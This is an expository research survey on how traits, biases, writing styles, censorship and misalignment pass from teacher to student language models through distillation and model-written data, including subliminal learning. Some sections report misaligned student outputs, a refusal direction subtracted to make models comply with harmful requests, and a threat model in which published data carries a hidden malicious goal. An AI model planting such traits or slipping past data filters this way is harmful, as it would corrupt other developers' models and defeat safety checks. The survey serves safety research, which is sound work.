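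All these comparisons have the same limitation as the TrustLLM results. The chat models were not the students' teachers and may not be the models the students were trained from, so a student's worse score could mean that it lost a safeguard, never acquired it, or copied a weakness in its teacher.

Developers' reports provide little of the missing evidence. Kini and colleagues surveyed the technical reports of eight models or model families for six kinds of test: safety, toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, ethics and performance on unfamiliar questions. The report on DeepSeek's distilled models covered only safety, and those on Qwen3, s1 and DeepScaleR covered none of the six. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports included safety and stereotypes, but no report had results for toxicity or privacy. Anyone building on a distilled model would therefore have to measure most of these behaviours themselves,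 and again after any later safety training.

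## Social bias, writing style and verbal habits

Unlike Kini and colleagues, Shimabucoro and colleagues ran the same tests on teacher and student models. Their 2024 study was one of the broadest profiles of passive inheritance at the time.

### Students that move away from their teachers

The teachers were Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from Mistral. The same two models and Llama 2 13B were the students, which gave six pairings, including two in which a model learned from its own answers. Each student trained for one pass on its teacher's answers to the 52,000 Alpaca prompts, which were not designed to provoke bias or abuse. The tests covered writing style, social bias, toxicity and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

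The table gives each student's scores before and after training. The "before" figures for Llama 2 7B and Mixtral are also the scores of the two teachers. The toxicity column shows the probability of toxic text when a model continues 300 highly toxic openings. The last column measures stereotyped answers to questions about disability that don't give enough information to answer. Zero means no bias.

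| Student | Teacher | Answer length (tokens) | Toxicity probability (%) | Disability bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Itself | 197 → 191 | 80 → 69 | 5.7 → 5.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mixtral | 197 → 330 | 80 → 89 | 5.7 → 2.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | 199 → 257 | 72 → 92 | 7.7 → 13.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | Mixtral | 199 → 285 | 72 → 93 | 7.7 → 10.9 |
| Mixtral | Llama 2 7B | 148 → 346 | 70 → 99 | 10.8 → 10.0 |
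| Mixtral | Itself | 148 → 134 | 70 → 81 | 10.8 → 13.2 |

The largest changes came when Mixtral learned from Llama 2 7B. Its answers more than doubled in length, and its toxicity rose by about 40%.

Students did not simply copy their teachers, since many of their scores did not move towards the teachers' scores. Mixtral's answers grew to 346 tokens, although its teacher averaged 197. Llama 2 7B wrote longer answers after learning from Mixtral, which wrote shorter answers than Llama had. Whenever the teacher was a different model, the student ended up more toxic than either model had been before. Llama 2 13B's disability bias nearly doubled after it learned from a teacher with less disability bias, but its gender bias fell from 13.3 to 7.7, close to the same teacher's 7.0.

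The training loss may be part of the explanation, because it trains the student to match the teacher only on the training prompts. The toxicity and bias tests use very different prompts, so the scores depend on how the weight changes generalise. This explanation is weaker for length, because the researchers measured it on 100 ordinary instructions.

Fine-tuning can also change a model whoever wrote the answers. Mixtral's toxicity rose from 70% to 81% after training on its own text, perhaps because fine-tuning undid some of its safety training. The self-trained models are therefore a better baseline than the original ones. Compared with that baseline, training on the other model's text added 18 points of toxicity to Mixtral and 20 to Llama 2 7B. Since Mixtral was originally less toxic than Llama 2 7B, the increase in Llama 2 7B can't be explained by it matching Mixtral's score.

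When judging answers, the students followed the teacher more closely. Shimabucoro and colleagues showed the models pairs of answers and asked which was better. After training on another model's answers, a student agreed with that model more often, by up to 13.2%. Students also chose answers from the teacher's model family more often, although their original preferences still had more influence than the new data. Mixtral's agreement with human judges fell by 9.9 points to 57.4% after it was trained on Llama 2 7B's answers. A developer who uses such a student to filter the next dataset would partly be applying the teacher's preferences.

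### Selecting answers for a wanted property

Shimabucoro and colleagues also tried to produce changes on purpose, which they call active inheritance. For each prompt *x* they collect a set 𝒴 of candidate answers, score every candidate with a function *f*, and train the student only on the best one:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} f(x, y')$$

The function can be a word count, or a toxicity score, for which the lowest value is selected. Magpie's preference pairs and its filters for the longest answers use similar selection.

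In one version, all the candidates came from Llama 2 7B. The control group trained on candidates picked at random.

| Property | Student | Before | Random answers | Selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | Llama 2 7B | 197 | 184 | 211 |
| Length (tokens) | Mixtral | 148 | 290 | 313 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Llama 2 7B | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Mixtral | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
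| Worst-case toxicity | Llama 2 7B | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
| Worst-case toxicity | Mixtral | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |

The random-selection control matters most for length. Mixtral's answers more than doubled in length after training on answers selected for length, but training on randomly selected answers produced nearly all of the same increase. When the candidates came from five different models, Llama 2 7B wrote longer answers after training on random selections (344 tokens) than on selections for length (326).

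The toxicity results are much stronger evidence for the method, since training on random answers reduced toxicity slightly in one student and raised it in the other. Perspective API, a commercial tool, both picked the training answers and scored the students, so some of the improvement may reflect how the tool measures toxicity.

### Bias in the data a model writes for itself

Developers often mix model-written examples with real ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, studied what happens when the added examples are biased. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both teacher and student. With *D*₀ for the real data and *D*a for the model's additions, the bias ratio is

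$$\gamma = \frac{|D_a|}{|D_0 \cup D_a|}$$

and the researchers varied it from 0% to 50%.

The researchers prompted the model for six types of bias. In the three contextual types, the bias comes from the surrounding information. The three contrastive types compare groups directly. In each set of three, one type names a single group, another names a combination such as a gender and a culture, and the third only hints at the group, for example through a person's name. In a separate "neutral" condition, they asked for biographies without mentioning gender.

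In one test, the model had to identify a person's profession from a biography. With every type of bias and at every ratio, it became more accurate for men and less accurate for women. It also raised its salary recommendations for both, but usually by more for men. How often each gender appeared cannot alone explain this, because in the neutral condition Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for five of the six professions.

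The results for culture depended on the task. Adding 10% or 20% of biased data generally improved performance on tasks only indirectly related to the bias, but even small amounts harmed performance on tasks such as detecting misogyny. The share of negative adjectives rose at the higher ratios of biased data in stories about Arabic characters, but fell in stories about Spanish characters.

GPT-4o-mini reacted in the opposite way. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on 89,600 biographies, half of them replaced with biased text, the salaries it recommended fell for men and rose for women. They suggest that alignment training had made the model more sensitive to gender bias. So developers cannot assume that biased data will push every student model the same way, even when the bias is deliberate.

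The team tried three remedies. The simplest puts a warning before each generated example: "The following text may contain bias." It worked best on gender bias and simple classification. The second replaces words for the group, such as "Arabic", with a mask, which helped most when biased examples made up only 5% of the data. The third adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} = \big(\mathbb{E}_{D_0}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{D_a}[\phi(x,y)]\big)^2$$

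Here φ is a numerical representation of a question and its answer. The penalty shrinks as the average representation of the generated data approaches that of the real data. The penalty worked better on broad classifications than on detailed tasks such as hiring. This may be partly because two datasets can have the same average but differ greatly in their treatment of individual groups. None of the three remedies worked across all tasks and types of bias.

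### Stylistic fingerprints

Style passes from teacher to student more reliably than social bias does. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that identified with 97.1% accuracy which of five commercial models had written a text. For example, ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often wrote "according to" and "based on". The classifier was still 88.9% accurate when the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words, and 91.4% accurate when another model had paraphrased the text.

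To test how training affects these fingerprints, the same team fine-tuned the base models of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on UltraChat's ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (chance is 50%). In a second experiment, they trained one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. The classifier could distinguish the copies 98.9% of the time.

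The second experiment shows that the two students differ depending on their teacher, but not that each resembles its own teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tests this resemblance directly. It identifies the ten sequences of word classes most characteristic of each candidate teacher, such as a particular order of nouns and verbs, and counts them in the students' answers. The students reproduced their own teacher's patterns more often than those of other candidates, in both mathematics and conversation. The patterns still appeared after formatting was removed, so the students had not merely copied a layout.

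Some of these marks are easy to see. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), every one of 200 answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct contained headings of the form "Step 1", about seven per answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers. A customised prompt can keep such phrases out of the training data, so their absence from a student model's answers is only weak evidence that it learned from a different model.

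In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could still detect fingerprints in distilled models and even tell apart LoRA adaptations of the same base model. How well this works depends on how similar the models are and how much evidence the text contains.

### Models that claim another developer

A chat model sometimes names the wrong company as its maker, which looks like direct evidence of the teacher it learned from. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models did this, most often naming OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) reports that most such false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

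Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such claims systematically in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They started with 50 prompts about a model's developer, technology and location, and rewrote them repeatedly to get past the model's usual answer. Under their strict score, an attempt succeeds only if the model falsely claims to be another known model. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max both did so in about 25% of attempts. Nearly a third of Qwen-Max's false claims involved Claude. In a harder test, DeepSeek-V3's answers counted only if they contained an identity-related keyword that was not in the prompt, and its rate fell to 7%.

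These scores are poor evidence that a developer deliberately trained on another company's model. Base models made more false claims than their chat versions (20.8% compared with 0.1% for Qwen2.5 7B). Lee and colleagues point out that a base model can pick up ChatGPT's self-descriptions from the web, and that some of the prompts encourage role-play or invention. The scores can also fail to reveal deliberate training. Microsoft deliberately trained Phi-4 on GPT text, but the model usually named Microsoft as its developer, sometimes together with OpenAI. The researchers infer that Microsoft had curated the relevant data.

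Very few examples may be enough to teach a model an identity. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's training data are about who the model is. According to *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), the model overgeneralized from them and sometimes says that its developer, Ai2, made other companies' models. If a Magpie-style teacher generates a question about who made it, its answer would be an example of this kind, and a developer could replace the name in that answer before training.

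### Political censorship

DeepSeek's R1 avoids many political questions about China, so the models distilled from it are a natural test of whether distillation passes on this avoidance. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 usually skipped its reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. Only 2.7% of its censored answers were open refusals.

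The six distilled models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the same prompts, or 15 to 30 questions each. DeepSeek had trained them on about 800,000 of R1's answers, so a model may not pick up a teacher's strong tendency even from a large amount of its text. The most likely reason is that few of the training questions were on topics R1 censors, although Naseh and colleagues did not examine that dataset.

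To test what happens when such occasions are present, they added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. With ten added examples, the student censored its answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30, it censored 95.5%. Ten copies of the same refusal, attached to different questions, led it to censor 98.5%.

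Standard tests would hardly have revealed the change. With 30 censored examples, the student scored 81.2% on a mathematics test, down from 84.6% without them, and did slightly better on two other reasoning tests. But the censorship spread to other political subjects, and the student began to answer some science questions without reasoning first.

In a Magpie-style dataset, a small cluster of questions about Taiwan that the model wrote itself could establish the habit. But the thirty examples in this experiment made up 3% of the data, and the same number might have little effect among 300,000 conversations.

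A model with a low censorship rate may still carry subtler traces of censorship. When *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) had the 70-billion-parameter distilled model list subjects it avoids, the list included anything that could damage China's image and interests. This suggests that the student retained some description of the restrictions without usually applying them. The finding is consistent with the low rates, since a model can list a subject and still discuss it.

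### OpenAI's goblins

The clearest public case of a verbal habit entering a company's own training data comes from OpenAI. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model sounded overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), the company checked for verbal tics and found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, but it did not consider these increases alarming.

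The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. This time the company found that the words were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", which instructed the model to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, the word appeared nearly 80 times as often in a Nerdy response as in other responses.

OpenAI traced the increase in its models' mentions of goblins and gremlins to reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions increased with the prompt, they rose by almost the same proportion without it.

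A model produces many answers during reinforcement learning, and developers can reuse some of them for SFT. If those answers contain the favoured words, SFT teaches the model to use them more often, and the next batch of answers contains even more of them. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

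OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI added an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that bans mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question.

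OpenAI did not isolate how much the reused answers contributed. The increase in GPT-5.5 fits a loop through SFT data, but the original reward, which OpenAI later removed, may also have influenced that model. Training one copy of the model with the creature words in its SFT data and another without them would separate the two effects. The creature words were easy to search for, unlike the traits in the subliminal learning experiments, which pass through text that never mentions them.

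### Repeated rounds

If each generation of models learns from the previous one, a small bias could grow with every round. Li and colleagues saw this happen when they mixed 3,600 real biographies with an equal share of text from the neutral condition in each round. Over the rounds, recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and the model selected fewer and fewer Arabic job candidates. Eventually its accuracy declined for every group, including the one that had benefited at first.

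Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested the question more widely and found that traits rarely grow stronger across generations. They gave each model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and had each generation write the training data for the next. In the SFT experiments, every generation started from the original model, so only the data carried the trait forward.

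Most traits faded or stayed level. One optimistic model grew steadily more optimistic when the initial trait came from 24 examples, but with 26 examples the trait almost vanished by the sixth round. When the researchers repeated the 24-example case ten times with new random seeds, the growth never recurred. In a related experiment that trained models on free-form documents instead of chat answers, the trait grew in 12 of 270 runs. Growth in these settings also tended to ruin the text, and the optimistic model ended up writing little more than lucky emojis.

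With preference training, by contrast, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, often while the text remained coherent. Roe and colleagues used DPO with the latest model's answers as chosen and the original model's answers as rejected. They continued from the latest weights each time, so every round pushed the model further from where it had started. Restarting from the original model in each round removed nearly all of the growth.

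This resembles what happens when a company keeps updating one model on users' preferences, and the researchers name sycophancy as a trait that users might reward. But their datasets were small, and they measured each trait with only 12 questions. It is also unclear why the results differ from those of the salary experiment, since the two teams used different traits and mixtures of data.

A trait can fade slowly enough to last for many generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to name the owl whenever someone asked it to choose an animal. The model then wrote sequences of numbers, and a fresh copy of the original Qwen model trained on those alone. After ten such steps in each of three chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls had fallen from 100% to 21.1%. The first step cut the share to 55.6%, and each later step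 preserved about 90% of what remained. The team had picked two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

The tenth generation also stopped mentioning owls when Vo and colleagues removed the system message used in training. But its activations still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the first teacher's on all 20 test prompts.

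## Traits transmitted by data that never mention them

The number sequences in Vo and colleagues' owl chains come from an experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). The paper was the first to demonstrate subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through text unrelated to it. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

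### The owl experiment

The main experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give an ordinary model, GPT-4.1 nano, a system message telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher receives a few numbers and continues the sequence with up to ten more, each between 0 and 999.
3. A filter discards every answer that is not a correctly formatted list of numbers.
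4. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the system message, trains on the remaining lists. This copy is the student.
5. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?" and count how often it names the owl.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reran the experiment with the original code. They had each teacher generate 30,000 continuations at temperature 1, kept 10,000 after filtering, and trained with prompt masking.

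In the original experiment, the student named its teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A second student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named that same favourite 12% of the time. This control is necessary because training on any data, even meaningless numbers, can change which animal a model names. Cloud and colleagues also tested the model before training. The student's preference shifted towards the teacher's for every animal and tree in the main comparison, according to *Subliminal Learning*, a summary by researchers at the chip company Graphcore.

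Other models gave less regular results, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to how they behave. Van der Weijden and colleagues used open models because fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 was no longer available. They added politicians to the list of favourites, and a Qwen2.5 7B student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured the elephant, the dog or the tiger became less likely than the control to name those animals. Ministral 8B picked up almost nothing from any teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a student sometimes acquires a related trait instead of the teacher's own.

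The training can also affect more than the model's preference. The share of Qwen's replies that simply named an animal fell from about 99% to about 50%, and many of the remaining replies were confused statements about the model's own identity or tastes.

### Misaligned teachers

Besides teachers with a harmless love of owls, Cloud and colleagues tested teachers with a dangerous disposition. They created these through emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, up from 0% (Nature Asia, *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks*, 2026). For example, it suggested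 that AI should enslave humans.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the prompts presented the insecure code as teaching material. It seems to matter that the insecure code is written for an unsuspecting user, not just that the code is insecure. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misbehaviour also varies from question to question.

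In emergent misalignment, the bad examples are visible in the training data, and a reviewer who understood security could remove them. Cloud and colleagues used a model already misaligned in this way to write number sequences. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but students trained on the remaining numbers still gave more misaligned answers than the controls. One student told a user who had had enough of her husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which Live Science used as the title of its article. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a student proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering.

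Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with material closer to real training data. A misaligned teacher solved mathematics problems and wrote out its reasoning, and they kept only solutions with a correct answer and no sign of misalignment in the reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Model-written code could also transmit traits, but not every trait passed through every kind of data. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out, for example, that a preference for sequoias passed through numbers but not through code.

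### Whether the filter missed a clue

A simpler explanation is that the filters left something meaningful in the data. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected this in Scientific American's article on the preprint, *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Perhaps the owl teacher favoured numbers that people also associate with owls.

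Cloud and colleagues looked for such clues by reading many examples and asking language models to classify the data. They also put the sequences into a model's prompt, without training on them, to see whether the model would pick up the trait. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish the numbers of a teacher with a preference for pandas from those of a neutral one. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

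The data may still contain information about the trait despite these failures. Training adds up small statistical differences over thousands of sequences, while a reader or classifier looking at one sequence at a time may see almost no evidence of the trait. The better evidence against an overlooked clue is that the same numbers failed to affect students built on a different model. If people or models in general associated the numbers with owls, a Qwen student should have responded to them too.

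### The theorem and a worked example

Cloud and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a student moves towards its teacher whatever inputs it trains on. They assume that both models start from the same weights, θ₀, and that the teacher acquired its trait through one small step of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce a loss. The student then takes one sufficiently small step to make its outputs more like the teacher's.

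The argument is short if the student minimises the squared difference between the outputs. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, *f(x; θ)* a model's outputs on an input *x*, and *J* the matrix that describes how these outputs respond to small changes in the weights around θ₀. With learning rate η, the student's step is

$$\delta = \eta\,J^{\top}\big(f(x;\theta_0+\Delta)-f(x;\theta_0)\big) \approx \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta$$

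and its overlap with the teacher's step is

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction from the teacher. The input *x* affects only *J*, so the result holds for number prompts as well as for questions about birds. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on *x* unchanged, to a first approximation. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the same structure for a network with separate outputs for the trait and for the training data.

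For example, suppose a teacher model has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is *a* + *b*, and its output on one number prompt is 2*a* − *b*. A training step that raises its preference for owls moves both weights to 1. The preference rises from 0 to 2, and the number output rises from 0 to 1, although nobody trained the teacher on numbers.

The student starts from the same weights and learns only to output 1 on the number prompt. With a learning rate of 0.1, its first step moves *a* to 0.2 and *b* to −0.1, which raises its liking for owls to 0.1. If it continues until its number output is exactly right, the weights reach 0.4 and −0.2 and its liking for owls reaches 0.2, a tenth of the teacher's. Other number prompts that depend on the two weights in different proportions could transmit more of the trait.

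Suppose another student starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. Its liking for owls is also 0, but its number output is 3. The first step towards the teacher's output of 1 moves *a* to 0.6 and *b* to −0.8, and its liking for owls falls to −0.2. This student has also moved closer to the teacher's weights. But the owl training accounts for only part of the difference between the two models' weights, so reducing that difference doesn't necessarily make the student like owls more.

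### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives the direction of a single training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training by repeating an experiment by Cloud and colleagues on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns from images of digits using the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's three spare outputs, using only random noise as input.

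Across 100 runs, the students recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. On 78% of training steps, the direction that matched the spare outputs also improved digit recognition. Its overlap with the direction for digit recognition was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the students matched the spare outputs just as well.

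Even with a shared start, little of a trait may pass from teacher to student, because the overlap can be close to zero. Zhang and Chen (2026) compared quantum and conventional networks in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. They trained a network to recognise both digits and clothes, then taught a copy of it, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the original network and learned only from the teacher's outputs for digits. A small conventional network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, while two image-recognition networks of another design picked up essentially none. In a separate test, transmission weakened when the teacher had moved too far from the shared start, where the approximation behind the theorem breaks down.

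The language-model experiments differ from the theorem's setting in other ways. The owl teacher has the same weights as the student before training and prefers owls only because of its system message. The theorem covers this case only if the message changes the model's outputs much as a small change in weights would. The student is also trained on sampled numbers instead of the teacher's full probabilities. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as expected with full probabilities but surprising with sampled tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when all the weights are trained, but other researchers dispute that conclusion. The theorem makes subliminal learning plausible, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect in language models.

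### Which models can teach each other

Cloud and colleagues paired teachers and students built on different models. GPT-4.1 nano students picked up a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's preferences from numbers it generated, but Qwen2.5 students did not. Most pairings of different GPT models also failed to transmit preferences. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers think OpenAI probably trained from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a model's weights. Models with different product names may therefore still share a starting checkpoint.

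*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar failure between OLMo and Qwen models, tested in both directions with three animals. The rate at which the student named the teacher's animal fell in four of the six tests, and the largest increase was from 11.9% to 13.2%.

According to the 2025 version, the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model. The Nature version widens this to "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models". The addition may refer to the method in *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026), in which a student with a different design first learns to imitate the teacher. DAIR.AI's summary of the Nature paper, *Subliminal Learning*, also lists replications on Gemma models, misalignment passed on through code, and digit experiments in which the two networks start from different weights.

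Brockers and colleagues found one reason different starting weights can work in the digit experiment. They gave the student new random weights in all its hidden layers but kept the teacher's original output layers, and the student still learned to recognise digits, though less efficiently. When the output layer for the digits was random, the student never did better than chance. So in this small network, compatible outputs matter more than identical weights throughout.

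In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition in language models. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small base model, that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They trained students on number sequences written by teachers that preferred an animal, and measured how much more probability a student gave to that animal than its control did.

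| What the teacher's and student's base models share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not random starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The table shows that transfer can occur without shared weights but is then far weaker. The small gains in the lower rows overstate the typical result because the medians exclude every run that failed to beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that damaged the student's language ability.

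The second row also clarifies what "shared initialisation" means for a language model. In the theorem, it refers to the weights at the point where the teacher's and the student's training diverges. For most chat models, that point is the finished base model or a later checkpoint. Two models that begin pretraining with the same random weights can still have different weights by then.

### How much of a safety weakness passes on

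A favourite animal is easy to measure, but a developer would care more about a student that stops refusing harmful requests. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of this weakness passes to a student through answers to harmless questions. They used the refusal direction described earlier for SafeSteer in reverse, subtracting it from the activations of two chat models to make them more likely to comply with such requests.

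The weakened teachers then answered 1,000 harmless prompts with greedy decoding. These answers became the training data for students with the same starting weights as their teachers, while control students trained on the normal model's answers to the same prompts. The researchers gave every model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 judged the replies. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies.

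| Steering strength | Llama 2 7B teacher | Llama 2 7B student | Qwen2.5 7B teacher | Qwen2.5 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| −0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| −0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| −0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| −0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The transfer ratio τ is the student's increase over its control, divided by the teacher's increase over the normal model. With *u* for the rate of unsafe replies,

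$$\tau = \frac{u_{\text{student}} - u_{\text{control student}}}{u_{\text{teacher}} - u_{\text{normal teacher}}}$$

At the strongest setting, Qwen's ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. Llama's is 0.32, but the steering also made 19% of the Llama teacher's test replies incoherent. At −0.20, where only 1% were incoherent, Llama's ratio is 0.25. Llama students stayed almost as safe as the control until their teacher complied with nearly everything, while Qwen students got worse from −0.10 onwards. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's alignment is more robust, but two models are too few to test that explanation.

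The control students show that training on harmless answers alone did not cause the loss. But the researchers did not steer a teacher in a random direction, so they can't tell whether the students inherited a specific weakness in refusing or reacted to text from a model disrupted by steering. They removed repetitive and failed answers but do not report checking for visible traces, such as a more eager tone. The result is good evidence that a weakness can pass through harmless questions, but weaker evidence that the answers contained no visible sign of it.

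### When a Magpie-style pipeline meets the conditions

Whether a Magpie dataset could transmit a trait in this way depends mainly on whether the model that trains on it shares a starting point with the model that wrote it. Xu and colleagues' Llama-3-8B student shared one with the teacher of Magpie-Air but not with the 70B teacher of Magpie-Pro. SmolLM2 also had a different starting point from the Llama model that wrote MagPie-Ultra. A model that trains on its own answers, as in ThinkSafe, meets the condition exactly.

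Even Magpie-Air doesn't closely match the theorem's conditions, because Meta's alignment training was far more than one small step. A closer match would be a company using its current chat model to write training data for a successor built on the same base.

Some further pretraining between the two generations may not prevent transfer. Tang and colleagues built teachers from the checkpoint of Pythia-160M at 85,000 pretraining steps, and the teachers' numbers affected later checkpoints more than they affected the 85,000-step checkpoint itself. In the Nature paper, as quoted by Live Science, Cloud and colleagues warn that a model misaligned at any point in its development might pass the misalignment on to later versions through its data, even if the developer removes all overt signs of it.

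A student from another model family is less likely to pick up the teacher's traits, but it still may. Most of the failed transfers involved number sequences, while Magpie queries cover a much wider range of subjects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the queries are broad.

Answers to ordinary instructions resemble Magpie data more closely than the number sequences do. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 teacher learned to count the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then answered the Alpaca instructions, which have nothing to do with counting letters. A student built on the same model counted letters better after training on those answers, but remained far less accurate than the teacher. When the *Subliminal Learning* preprint appeared, a reader on LessWrong guessed that the effect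 could strengthen tendencies a model already had but not teach it anything new. The letter-counting result doesn't settle this, since the student may already have had some of the skill.

All these experiments differ from a normal Magpie pipeline. The researchers gave each teacher its trait on purpose, usually a strong one, whereas a developer's teacher would have many weaker tendencies that nobody chose. The prompts also came from researchers or existing datasets, so the experiments don't measure how a trait might affect the questions a Magpie teacher writes.

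Researchers could test for this kind of transmission directly by giving a Magpie teacher a known trait, having it write both queries and answers, and removing every conversation related to the trait. They would then train one student from the teacher's base model and another from a model in a different family. Comparing these students with others trained on the same teacher's answers to fixed queries would show how much the self-written queries add.

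The transmission of traits between models that share a starting point is also a security concern when datasets are public. Oskar Hollinsworth of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, who reviewed the Nature paper, told Live Science that someone could give a model a hidden malicious goal and publish useful training data that the model wrote. If others fine-tuned the same base model on those data, their models might acquire the goal. He considers accidents more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

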